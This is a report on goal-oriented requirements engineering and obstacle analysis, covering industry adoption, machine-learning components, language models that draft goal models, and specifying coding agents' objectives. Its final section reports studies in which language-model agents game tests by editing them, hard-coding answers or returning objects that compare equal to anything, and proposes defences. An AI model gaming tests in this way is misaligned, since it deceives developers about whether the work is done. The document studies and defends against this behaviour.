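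The worry about scale is partly justified. The London ambulance model in i* took 79 diagrams, and nobody can take in 640 goals at once. But the CEDITI consultants did deliver models of that size, using a tool that lets readers zoom in and follow links. Keeping a large model up to date may be the greater burden. The engineers in the GRL course were astonished to learn they would have to revise the goal model as the design changed. Their company normally left its textual requirements alone after the requirements phase and wrote new ones for each project. Van Lamsweerde's effort figures don't include this updating, because they only cover work up to the delivery of the consultants' document.

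Horkoff and colleagues think that having to "pick a side" among the frameworks also deters newcomers, and admit that they mostly belong to the i* side themselves. Daun and colleagues chose GRL over i* because industry prefers standardised languages, but GRL had been a standard for six years when Wagner and colleagues began their survey, and goal diagrams were still rare. Wagner and colleagues point out that universities now widely teach UML, which may matter more than having a standard.

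Even an analyst who knows the notation may not know how to begin. *Using i\*, in Requirements Projects* describes three European air traffic projects in which Maiden, Jones and colleagues found it harder than expected to produce a first i\* model. Their solution was to start with a simple diagram of the data passing between the new system and its surroundings. They wrote that i\* had not spread widely in industry after more than ten years, despite what they considered its undoubted strengths.

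Most of the evidence suggests that adoption stayed limited because the benefit comes later than the cost and is harder to see. A company pays for the modelling at the start, sometimes before it knows whether the project will go ahead, and the benefit is largely problems that do not happen. Van Lamsweerde lists the difficulty of measuring this benefit among the main obstacles to adoption, along with the perception that requirements documents are bulky, out of date and remote from the working program that customers pay for. Researchers have provided little evidence of the benefit, since few of their papers contain a controlled experiment and few of their case studies took place in real projects.

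Some of the practitioners who said they had no need may have been right. A team that can correct a mistake on its website the same afternoon gains little from predicting it. Huawei, by contrast, could not deliver partial products to its customers and improve them later. But the problem that obstacle analysis addresses also affects other kinds of companies. In a companion analysis of the same survey, Wagner and colleagues identified missing completeness checks as an important cause of requirements problems.

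### What spread without the notation

Many software teams use some of these ideas under other names. They write user stories, which are short statements of what a type of user needs and why. The "why" plays the same role as the parent goal in KAOS, although the format comes from agile development, where teams work in short cycles and revise their plans often. About half the organisations in the survey by Wagner and colleagues also defined acceptance criteria for their requirements, which requires someone to state what counts as meeting a requirement.

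In the tool at Huawei, engineers could attach a user story and a few test scenarios to each goal. In a car park example, the goal is to report whether each zone is full. The reason given in the user story, that drivers might not find a space, is an obstacle. An engineer can write that reason without knowing how KAOS defines an obstacle. The NASA rotorcraft analysts took a similar approach, using tables and drawing goal graphs only where people disagreed.

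However, an informal version such as a user story has a place for the user, the need and the reason, but not for the assumptions about the world that must hold for the feature to serve that reason. The car park story does not mention that the sensors must count correctly or that drivers must look at the display. A team can add such assumptions, but nothing in the format prompts it to.

A diagram can also reveal gaps that are hard to see in a list. In one of the air traffic projects, a planning system for UK airspace, Maiden and colleagues held a workshop where participants listed in a table how the people and systems would depend on one another. When an analyst drew the table as an i* diagram, the team was surprised to see that it had described three unconnected systems. Further analysis showed that the connections existed but were missing from the table.

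The notation did not always have this effect. In an earlier project to build software that would help pairs of controllers keep aircraft apart, nearly every dependency in the diagram involved the new software, and the diagram did not show how the two controllers depended on each other. Some team members thought of the project as a piece of software rather than a change in the controllers' work, and drew the diagram accordingly.

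## Obstacle analysis for machine-learning components

A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from examples, rather than from rules a programmer writes to meet the requirement analysts have assigned. Nobody writes down how to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, so analysts have no complete specification S from which to deduce that a car will brake in time.

The assumptions are also harder to find because they are implicit in the training data. If the training images contain few children, the detector may work well only for adults. But nobody has written "pedestrians are adults" in the goal model, where a reviewer could question it.

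Learned components normally make occasional errors, so a goal of detecting every pedestrian is bound to fail. Engineers can instead require a success rate, such as 90%, but an average can hide errors that are concentrated in particular cases. A detector that finds every adult and no children scores 95% on a test in which 5% of the pedestrians are children. The obstacles worth looking for are therefore conditions that make errors much more common.

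### Assigning goals to learned models

Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, describe using KAOS with a UK law-enforcement agency to design a system that would help investigators identify suspects in online child sexual abuse. Interviews with 11 investigators produced 557 distinct goals, and the prototype covers 30 leaf goals. The team assigned 15 of these to learned models, 13 to ordinary software and 2 to investigators.

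To realise a goal, a learned model needs labelled examples as well as the right inputs and outputs. Psychologists and linguists on the project produced almost 200,000 labelled examples using 809 codes, but only 165 codes matched anything in the goals. Where a goal had no suitable label, the team had to add one, ask for more data, change the goal, or assign the goal to a person or ordinary software. Some of the investigators' terms, such as "high harm", were too vague to label.

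A requirement on a learned model then sets thresholds. For example, precision of at least 0.75 means at least three quarters of the passages the model flags are correct, and recall of at least 0.85 means it finds at least 85% of the passages it should. The team cared more about recall because failing to find evidence seemed riskier than raising a false alarm.

Alrajeh and colleagues published results for three text features. For the feature with 957 labelled examples, a neural network called BERT reached a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.94. For the feature with only 72 examples, BERT's precision was 0.62, while a program that learns logical rules reached 0.83, and both had perfect recall. For the feature with 664 examples, BERT's recall was 0.78 and the rule learner's was 0.70, so neither would meet the example threshold. In such cases the team restructures the data, revises the goal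 or reassigns it. The team therefore has to test a model to find out whether it can realise a goal, and the result can change with more data.

The team adapted four KAOS activities, but not obstacle analysis. Thresholds limit how often a model can be wrong without showing the conditions in which it is wrong.

### From failed scenarios to obstacles

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) look for those conditions by making the system fail in simulation. They apply their framework, REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), to a simple automatic braking system, in which a conventional controller brakes when a learned detector finds a pedestrian close enough.

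The engineers first write a grammar that defines what a driving scenario can contain. Each scenario combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog. A search program generates scenarios from the grammar and runs them in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program favours scenarios that lead to a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking.

REAL then separates *valid* failures from *spurious* ones. A failure is valid if the scenario is physically plausible and within the car's intended operating conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues count 50% fog as within those conditions and extreme fog as outside them. Only valid failures count as requirement violations. Spurious failures suggest that the engineers have not stated the operating conditions precisely enough.

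This filter sets failures aside for two different reasons. A pedestrian walking through a wall is impossible, so that scenario would also fail the domain-consistency test in KAOS. Extreme fog does occur, so excluding it assumes that the car never drives itself in such fog. In KAOS, some agent has to be responsible for ensuring this, perhaps the driver or a sensor that prevents the system from starting. If no agent is responsible, declaring fog out of scope is like weakening a goal until it no longer fails.

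The next step is to group valid failures and attach each group to the goal model as an obstacle. Bennaceur and colleagues did this by hand. They note that software could propose obstacles by comparing failed and successful runs, as in the 2012 work on learning from counterexamples. The obstacle *PedestrianSizeTooSmall* threatens the goal of detecting pedestrians, because a visible child can still occupy too little of the image. *AdverseWeather* threatens the assumption that pedestrians are visible.

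Finally, the engineers choose a repair. They can change the training data, the model, or the system around it, which are all part of the specification S. They can also refine the requirement R, or revise the description of the domain D to make its limits explicit. Then they test again, because a repair can cause new failures. Bennaceur and colleagues do not guarantee that this cycle ends.

### The pedestrian-braking experiment

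The detector was YOLOv5s, the smaller of two versions of an object detector, trained on a general collection of images. Bennaceur and colleagues varied a few conditions at a time:

| What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: pedestrian type, clothing, direction and location | 25 | Unreliable for adults and children |
| Adult or child | not stated | Children consistently missed, adults detected more reliably |
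| Distance and crossing direction | 15 per combination, for adults and children | Failures at short distance |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 each for adults and children | Children unreliable, at least one late stop for an adult in bright clothes |
| 50% fog | 5 each for adults and children | Children consistently missed, adults sometimes detected late |

They grouped the failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, pedestrians who do not stand out from the background, and poor visibility.

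The evidence is clearest for the first. The evidence about fog is weaker, because the detector also missed children in clear weather, so those misses do not show that fog made a difference. The remaining evidence is lower confidence, slower processing and an occasional late detection among five runs with adults. Fog is also not strictly an obstacle, because the system apparently detected most adults in fog in time. "Adverse weather" is better understood as a condition that makes failure more likely.

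The search could find only combinations of what the grammar contained, and the researchers had put size, clothing and weather in it. The result closest to a discovery was the system's failure to handle an adult at short distance. This led the researchers to suspect background clutter and refine the domain properties about how well a pedestrian stands out.

Bennaceur and colleagues explicitly do not claim to find every failure. Their results depend on the scenarios explored, the grammar, and the rule for what counts as valid. Covering a pedestrian who falls over, a dog that runs into the road, or a pedestrian who encounters a cyclist would require a larger grammar. Regression has the same limit.

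### Comparing the repairs

They then tried five repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Model: use the larger YOLOv5m | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but processing time rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds and short-distance failures persisted |
| Data: retrain on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
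| Data: retrain on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and fog persisted |
| System: brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirement: state limits on visibility, processing time and confidence, and promise graded braking | No separate measurement |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's late braking on its slower processing. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so unless the delay builds up over many images, something else probably contributed.

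Retraining on 1,000 examples worked best, but those examples came from a dataset made with CARLA, the simulator that the researchers also used for testing. The detector may have learned what CARLA's children look like, and that knowledge would help much less on a real street.

The change to the braking rule is attractive because it needs no retraining and doesn't depend on why the detector is unsure. It probably causes more unnecessary braking, which was already a problem with the original system, but the researchers don't report how often this happened. With only 25 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 26%.

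Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that the braking system needed coordinated changes at several levels, and that more data or a better model would not have been enough. Their figures do not support this, since retraining alone removed the collisions in the scenarios that had failed and fixed braking in fog. Elsewhere they mention that failures linked to clothing and bad weather remained after retraining, which would support their conclusion but is hard to reconcile with successful braking in every foggy run.

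### Checking for obstacles while the system runs

Some agent must be responsible for the assumption that a system stays within its intended operating conditions, and software can sometimes be that agent. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on a small rover meant for construction sites. The rover's object detector was trained mostly on images taken in clear weather, but dust, rain and glare can interfere with the camera.

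A second neural network, the *behaviour oracle*, receives the same images and predicts how much the conditions reduce the detector's recall. The researchers train it by adding simulated dust, rain and lens flare to images and measuring how the detector performs. The rover's KAOS model contains two obstacles based on these predictions:

- *Degraded*: recall falls by 5% to 10%. The rover slows down and keeps further away from objects.
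- *Compromised*: recall falls by 10% or more. The rover stops.

The software evaluates the goal model whenever the rover's state changes and restores normal operation when the obstacle disappears. In one scenario, a passing truck raises dust and the rover slows down. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera and the rover halts.

These obstacles describe a loss of performance rather than its cause, so the same response could work for causes that nobody listed. But the designers trained the oracle on conditions they could describe and simulate, and its predictions may be wrong for others. The oracle also measures performance relative to clear weather. If a detector misses every child in clear weather, its recall for children cannot drop further in dust, so the oracle would not flag the failure. The oracle is also a learned component, so its failure to flag a compromised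 detector belongs on the list of obstacles.

In a third scenario, a goal is too strict. The rover's original model requires a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals, so a slightly different reading makes the goal fail even if the difference is only sensor noise. Langford and colleagues replace this goal with one that can be partly satisfied within 14 kilopascals of the target, which avoids an unnecessary emergency response.

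The three scenarios show how the mechanism works, but not how often the oracle is right or how many accidents it would prevent. Pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale trial on a construction site.

*Anunnaki* (Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, 2024), a later framework from the same group, divides the monitoring and management of learned components into separate services that engineers can combine. The group demonstrated it on a rover and a drone. Bennaceur and colleagues point out that Anunnaki uses obstacle analysis to adapt the system but does not use failures to revise the requirements. That could matter on a very dusty site, where a rover might avoid every collision by hardly moving. Someone would then have to reconsider what the rover is for, or whether a camera is the right sensor.

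### Does calling a failure an obstacle add anything?

A machine-learning engineer could object that REAL mostly renames test failures. The detector missed children, so the researchers trained it on more examples of children, which they could have done without a goal model.

Bennaceur and colleagues reply that the goal model connects each failure to the goal it defeats, the assumption it casts doubt on and the possible repairs. They accept that their results do not separate the effect of REAL from that of ordinary techniques such as retraining. The larger detector shows why the connection to a goal is useful, because it had a better accuracy score but the car still braked too late. However, any team that tested the whole car in the simulator would have noticed this.

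Safety engineers also have other ways to make such connections. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a car that must identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably. It is difficult to derive requirements on data coverage, robustness and accuracy from this, and engineers rarely explain how theirs follow from it. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) derives requirements for a lane-detection model from the hazards of a car that keeps itself in its lane. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies AMLAS, a process developed at the University of York, to pedestrian emergency braking. AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

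Obstacle analysis mainly adds a wider choice of repairs to this kind of traceability, because engineers also consider whether the requirement or the assumptions might be wrong. The braking experiment was a poor test of that advantage because retraining on images of children dealt with both obstacles. One threatened a goal and the other an assumption, so they might have needed different repairs. The distinction matters more when retraining cannot work. Langford and colleagues observe that no amount of training lets a detector identify something completely hidden behind a dust cloud. The engineers then have to add another sensor, make the vehicle slow down, or stop promising that it can operate in dust.

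Researchers could test whether the goal model leads to better choices by giving two teams the same failures and simulator time, having only one team use REAL, and then testing both systems on new scenarios. Bennaceur and colleagues call for controlled comparisons of this kind. They also plan studies with practitioners, since no outside stakeholders took part in the experiment. The researchers chose the goals and repairs themselves, so passengers and pedestrians had no say in how much unnecessary braking to accept for fewer collisions.

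## Language models as authors of goal models and obstacles

A goal model takes weeks or months of skilled work, which partly explains why few companies build one. A language model can draft one in minutes. In 2023 Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft GRL models for two case studies, and later systems produce KAOS hierarchies. A draft can miss stated goals, link goals wrongly, overlook obstacles or propose poor resolutions. Each kind of error needs its own test, because a language model that does one step well may do the next badly.

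### Extracting goals from interviews

Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract goals from 34 interviews. Graduate students had interviewed classmates about web applications they used, such as email and job-search sites, and had then listed the goals by hand. The automated method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads four turns of the conversation at a time, moving forward two turns at each step, and lists any goals the speakers express. The prompt includes van Lamsweerde's definition of a goal.
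2. For each goal, GPT-4o picks out the phrases in the transcript that support it.
3. The program repeats the extraction ten times, because GPT-4o can miss a goal in one run and find it in another.
4. A clustering program groups goals with similar wording, and the method keeps one goal at random from each group.
5. GPT-4o writes the links between the goals as Python code, adding two or three higher-level goals that the speakers only implied. Any model that contains a loop or does not run has to be generated again.

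When GPT-4o read a whole transcript at once, it took too many goals from the early part, and about 16% of the phrases it cited did not appear in the transcript. When it read four turns at a time, that share fell to about 6%. The clustering step loses some goals. For example, it grouped "push code to version control" with "edit text-based files", and the program kept only one of the two.

Sharfuddin and Breaux checked the extracted goals by hand and found only two without support in the transcript. One of the two shows a risk for obstacle analysis, because a stakeholder had described an obstacle, being unable to save or read posts offline, and GPT-4o recorded saving or reading them offline as a goal.

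GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals on the students' lists, or 69%. (The published figure is 62% because its denominator also includes 30 goals that GPT-4o found and the students missed.) Some of the goals it missed were not in the transcripts. For example, one student listed searching for songs by title, but the stakeholder had talked about searching by mood or keyword. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. Even this result is useful as a first draft for an analyst to correct.

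### Refinement links

The links between goals were less reliable. Sharfuddin and Breaux judged 550 pairs of goals and agreed with GPT-4o on 72.2% of them. They accepted 227 of the 300 links it had made, and thought 80 of the 250 pairs it had left unlinked should have had a link. Most pairs in a goal model have no link, so at the same rate a model with 20 goals and 16 links would be missing roughly 50 links. Some links also pointed the wrong way. GPT-4o treated "accessible and integrated communication system" as a way of achieving "share documents instantly with teammates", although the first goal is broader and should have been the parent.

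People also find it hard to judge whether one goal refines another. When the two researchers first labelled the same 50 pairs independently, they agreed only modestly. They did better on a second attempt, but only after writing four rules. Under these rules, a goal refines another if it is a narrower version of the other goal, a step towards it, or a way for the system to support it.

That relation is much weaker than refinement in KAOS. Sharfuddin and Breaux excluded AND-refinements, so they did not test whether a set of subgoals is enough to guarantee the parent goal. They also left agents, conflicts and obstacles to future work.

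### Goal models from negotiation

*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short project description instead of interviews. Five language-model agents write requirements from the viewpoints of safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness and responsibility. All five run on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with different instructions. When their requirements conflict, the agents negotiate for up to three rounds. The program then merges duplicates, arranges the results in a KAOS hierarchy, and checks them against industry standards.

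In a self-driving car project, the safety agent wanted to allow 500 milliseconds for combining and checking the sensor data, but the efficiency agent allowed only 30. They settled on three goals:

- A fast process finishes within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases.
- When something looks abnormal, a thorough check runs in the background for up to 500 milliseconds.
- Until that check finishes, the car keeps planning with the fast result.

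This is a more sensible design than a compromise. But the parent goal is to "ensure safe and efficient sensor fusion", and none of the three subgoals sets a required accuracy for either process. Software could meet every deadline and still report the wrong position for a pedestrian, so the refinement is incomplete. The third subgoal also creates an obvious obstacle, because the car acts on a suspect result while the check runs. At 50 km/h it travels about 7 metres in that time. QUARE has no step for deriving obstacles. Its goal format includes a description, a level and a rationale, but no field for the responsible agent or for the domain properties that a refinement depends on.

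Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five projects, including a cash machine and a library system. They compared it with two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, which they had to rebuild because neither had public code. QUARE produced 35 requirements per project on average, against 24 for MARE and 28 for iReDev. Its requirements covered 98.2% of the applicable clauses in the industry standards, while the other two systems covered about 48%.

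The second result is hard to interpret. A language model decided which clauses were covered, and partial coverage counted as full coverage. Cheng and colleagues attribute QUARE's lead to its final stage, which looks up the clauses, because the other systems have no such stage. But they also report that this stage left the requirements' text unchanged, so it is unclear how it could have improved coverage.

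They also had a language model rate the requirements from 1 to 5. Two people then rated a sample of 74 without knowing which system had produced each one:

| Criterion | Rated by | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Language model | 3.95 | 3.95 | 4.97 |
| Verifiability | People | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Feasibility | Language model | 3.73 | 3.73 | 4.97 |
| Feasibility | People | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.30 |

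QUARE ranked first either way, but its lead on feasibility shrank from more than a point to almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues think the language model was more sensitive to numerical thresholds and references to standards, which QUARE produces more often. If so, a language-model judge can give requirements higher scores for looking precise.

### Recording why a requirement survived

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next system, records the negotiation as a formal argument. A critique attacks a proposal, and a revised proposal attacks both the critique and the version it replaces. A proposal survives if nothing attacks it or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers. Reviewers can then trace why the system kept a requirement, although on average only 41% of the requirements had a complete trace.

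Three outside raters scored how well each decision was justified. On 21 requirements, ArgRE averaged 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for a version without the formal arguments. However, the raters saw an argument graph and explanations for ArgRE but only a list of requirements for the other version, so some difference was to be expected. The raters' agreement was also weak. Coverage of the standards fell from 98.2% to 84.7% because the stricter rule discards more requirements.

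The rule can also restore a proposal that the negotiators have abandoned. In the sensor example, a revision replaced the 500-millisecond proposal, and the final design then replaced that revision. Defeating the revision removed the last attack on the original, so the system accepted both the original and the final design. Cheng and colleagues defend keeping the original as a record of the initial intent, and they merge the two at a later stage.

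### What a valid graph leaves open

Every system in the two studies, including MARE and iReDev, produced graphs without loops and got a perfect score for logical consistency. These checks are worth running, because a goal that depends on itself is a mistake. But they can't show that a refinement is complete, as the sensor example illustrates, or that all the obstacles to its assumptions have been found.

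In the ArgRE paper, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that automated checks cannot establish whether a safety goal is sufficient or whether relevant hazards are missing. In the QUARE paper, they explain that they did not measure precision or recall because open-ended requirements have no standard list of right answers. For obstacles, researchers can build at least a partial list of right answers from later failures, as they did from reported incidents in the hospital studies of FMEA.

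### Explaining and rating a known hazard

Car manufacturers carry out a hazard analysis under the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers take a malfunction, describe how it could hurt somebody in a particular situation, and rate the risk. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that applies drive force when it should not.

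Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were tested on 1,000 of these cases. Each model received the malfunction, the resulting hazard and details such as the road, weather, speed and nearby traffic. It had to explain how harm would occur and who would be at risk. Another language model scored the answers by comparing them with those of certified engineers, and its scores agreed well with engineers' ratings on a sample.

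With worked examples in the prompt, the models nearly always named the right people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for the chain of events leading to the harm. Wu and colleagues found that the models tended to leave out details of the situation that were critical to the hazard. The models gave plausible-sounding explanations but often didn't explain why the malfunction was dangerous on the given road at the given speed.

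The models rated risk poorly too. Engineers judge how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries would be, and whether the people involved could still avoid them. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare risk levels the same weight as common ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their ratings worse. The share of cases rated safety-critical by engineers that the models wrongly rated as not safety-critical rose from 15% to 41%. In obstacle analysis, the equivalent mistake is to dismiss a serious obstacle as not worth resolving.

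The models also had to write a safety goal for each case. A safety goal is close to the prevention tactic because it states what the car must not do. The best average score for matching the engineers' intent was 0.557 out of 1. Language models therefore need supervision when they propose resolutions, even when the hazard has already been identified.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a common division of labour in STPA, in which the language model supplies breadth and recall and the engineer supplies judgement. The SAFARI results are a good reason to leave judgement to the engineer, but they do not show whether language models have the recall, because the models received the malfunction and the hazard rather than having to identify them.

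### Reviewing requirements for gaps

*MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to testing recall. The researchers asked models to review 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station, and compared the results with the judgement of a three-person panel. Two of the review criteria matter most for goal models. A requirement is "correct" if it accurately represents the need it comes from, and "complete" if it describes enough to meet that need.

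Each model reviewed the requirements 100 times unaided and 100 times with a list of rules explaining how experts apply the criteria. The table gives the counts implied by the median error rates:

| Model | Expert rules | Incorrect requirements missed (of 9) | Correct ones flagged (of 4) | Incomplete requirements missed (of 2) | Complete ones flagged (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
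| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

Without the rules, both models missed most of the requirements that misrepresented a need, even though they had the project documents. With the rules, they typically found all of them but also raised some false alarms. The rules contain no facts about the device, so the models seem to have lacked clear criteria. However, the same panel produced both the rules and the correct answers, and 13 requirements is a small sample.

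GPT-5.6 Sol typically called all 13 requirements incomplete, so it missed no gaps, but a reviewer would learn nothing from its answer. Similarly, a language model that listed every conceivable obstacle to a goal would have excellent recall, but its list would be useless.

Newer models may not fix this on their own. Shefa and colleagues report that in their earlier benchmark of ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from five generations, performance did not improve steadily from one generation to the next.

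### Premature and invented requirements

A draft can resemble an expert's work and still be wrong. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an unspecified version of Claude to write parts of the documents for an unmanned military ground vehicle, then compared the results with experts' versions from a US defence teaching case. Once the prompts specified the length of each answer, Claude's text scored 0.993 out of 1 for similarity to the experts' text. But when the researchers read Claude's answers closely, they found three recurring faults.

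The first was writing requirements too early. The document was supposed to state needs, but more than half of Claude's answers to 35 prompts for needs gave requirements instead. Where the experts had asked for compliance with environmental law, Claude specified operation between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius and in sandstorms. In KAOS terms, it stated a leaf goal without its parent, which hides other ways to meet the parent goal. An analyst can partly repair this by asking WHY the vehicle needs that temperature range.

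Claude also invented numbers. It put the cost of one vehicle at $383 million, while the experts' figure was $0.6 million. In a separate answer, it put the cost of buying and maintaining the vehicles at $25 million, less than a tenth of its estimate for a single vehicle.

Finally, Claude added requirements that nobody needed, such as an arbitrary number of hours of operation without fresh supplies. Yue's test for pertinence would help identify them, since such a requirement isn't used to prove any goal. But the test fails if the language model also invents a goal to justify the requirement.

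These models are now old, and the faults come from one version of Claude on one case, so the study does not show how often current models make the same mistakes. The invented numbers are still a concern when a language model also does the judging, because QUARE's judge seems to have responded to numerical thresholds.

### Plausible and true domain properties

A language model can suggest conditions that are missing from the domain description, which regression cannot do, because its training data includes accident reports, equipment manuals and user complaints. If asked how an aircraft's wheels could fail to turn on a runway, it might well mention that one landing gear can still be in the air, which is the condition the analysts in the runway example lacked.

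The risk of using a language model depends on what analysts do with its output. If it proposes an obstacle that cannot occur, they waste time checking it or, at worst, pay for an unnecessary countermeasure. If it proposes a false domain property and they use that property to rule out an obstacle, they drop a real failure from the list. A language model could easily write a property like D4 in the runway example, which says that wheels turn if they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. D4 sounds right and is usually true. Analysts should therefore use a language model to look for more ways in which the wheels could fail to turn, but should not rely on it to conclude that there are none.

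Broad knowledge is also a poor substitute for local facts. A language model might guess that ambulance crews sometimes take a different vehicle from the one assigned. But it could not know that this was an established practice at the London Ambulance Service in 1992 unless it had read about it, and an analyst would have had to ask the crews to find out. Sharfuddin and Breaux's tracing step could help separate facts from guesses. Each proposed domain property would come with the interview phrase or document that supports it, and analysts would ask an expert about any property without one.

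ArgRE has a similar safeguard, which flags a goal if no passage in a collection of standards and technical references resembles it closely enough. But a false statement can closely resemble a true one, so one like "The wheels turn when the aircraft is moving on the runway" would probably pass.

The London case is no longer a fair test of whether language models can find obstacles, because the inquiry report and van Lamsweerde and Letier's tables are public and a language model may repeat them. A prospective test would avoid this if the system's documents and problem reports were private. Researchers could give one copy of a language model the leaf goals and assumptions, and ask another copy only what could go wrong. Comparing the two lists with the problem reports would show whether the goal model helps a language model find obstacles or whether general knowledge is enough.

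## Specifying the objectives of language-model agents

A language model can receive goals as well as write them. A language-model agent works on a request by itself, running programs and editing files until it reports that the task is complete. Like the designers of the automatic handbrake, whoever writes the request wants one thing but can only measure another, and assumes that the two go together.

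### A worked example: making the tests pass

In an example invented for this report, a developer maintains a meeting scheduler whose invitations show the wrong hour to people in other time zones. The developer writes several tests, which are short programs that run the scheduler on a chosen meeting and compare the result with the right answer. One test checks that a meeting at 15:00 in London appears as 16:00 in Brussels. The tests fail, so the developer tells a language-model agent to make them pass within an hour.

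The developer's goal is that the defect is fixed within the hour. It has an AND-refinement into two leaf goals:

- DefectReported ⇒ ◇≤1h TestsPass (the language-model agent is responsible)
- TestsPass ⇒ DefectFixed (assumption)

Only the first appears in the request. The second is a hidden assumption, and it fails if ◇(TestsPass ∧ ¬DefectFixed).

To find causes, the developer can ask what has to be true for a passing test to show that the defect is gone. The tests must be the ones the developer wrote. The program must find the right hour by a method that also works for other meetings. And the tests must cover what users complained about. Negating these conditions gives three ways to fail:

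- *TestsEdited*: the language-model agent has changed a test, for example so that it expects 15:00 in Brussels.
- *CasesHardCoded*: the program recognises the meetings in the tests and returns stored answers.
- *BehaviourUntested*: the program is still wrong in a case that no test covers, such as the weeks in March when New York has changed its clocks and London has not.

Editing a test does not by itself make the assumption false, because somebody can edit a test and also fix the defect. The full obstacle is therefore ◇(TestsPass ∧ ¬DefectFixed ∧ TestsEdited), and the other two have the same form. The completion procedure from the runway example then gives the residual obstacle:

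O\* = ◇(TestsPass ∧ ¬DefectFixed ∧ ¬TestsEdited ∧ ¬CasesHardCoded ∧ ¬BehaviourUntested)

O\* matters because the defect can remain even when the tests are intact and cover the complaint, and the program contains no stored answers. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) observed models writing programs that return a special object that counts as equal to anything, which none of the three names describes. A test that checks whether the result equals 16:00 then passes, whatever hour the invitation shows.

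### How often language models exploit tests

Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating. On larger tasks with several files, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short tasks with one wrong value, it cheated in 2.9%.

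Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including hard-coding cases and writing programs that changed their output depending on how many times a test had called them.

The researchers also measured what reduced cheating when tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short tasks | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%; o3 fell from over 85% to 33% |
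| Stricter prompt, larger tasks | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50% |
| Read-only tests, larger tasks | No successful edits, but hard-coding and false comparisons remained possible |
| Hidden tests, larger tasks | Almost none succeeded, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, larger tasks | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

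The low figure for hidden tests is largely a result of how the researchers measured cheating. A model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer it has never seen, so the figure does not show that models stopped trying to cheat.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones still exploit such opportunities. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven frontier language-model agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure does not estimate how often agents exploit shortcuts in ordinary work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems frontier models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

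### Resolutions for the coding example

The scheduler's developer can use these results to choose a resolution for each obstacle.

- *TestsEdited*: prevention. File permissions can make the tests read-only, which makes the operating system responsible for this goal instead of the language-model agent.
- *CasesHardCoded*: reduction. The developer can keep some tests back and run them at the end. *EvilGenie* (2025) found this useful but not foolproof, since some rough-and-ready solutions passed the held-out tests without solving the problem in general. On clearly specified problems, no other kind of exploit passed them all.
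- *BehaviourUntested*: prevention, by writing down the rules for clock changes and testing them before the work begins.
- O\*: mitigation. The developer can release the new version to a few people abroad, ask them whether the hour is right, and keep the old version ready in case it is not. This does not depend on knowing how the tests came to pass.

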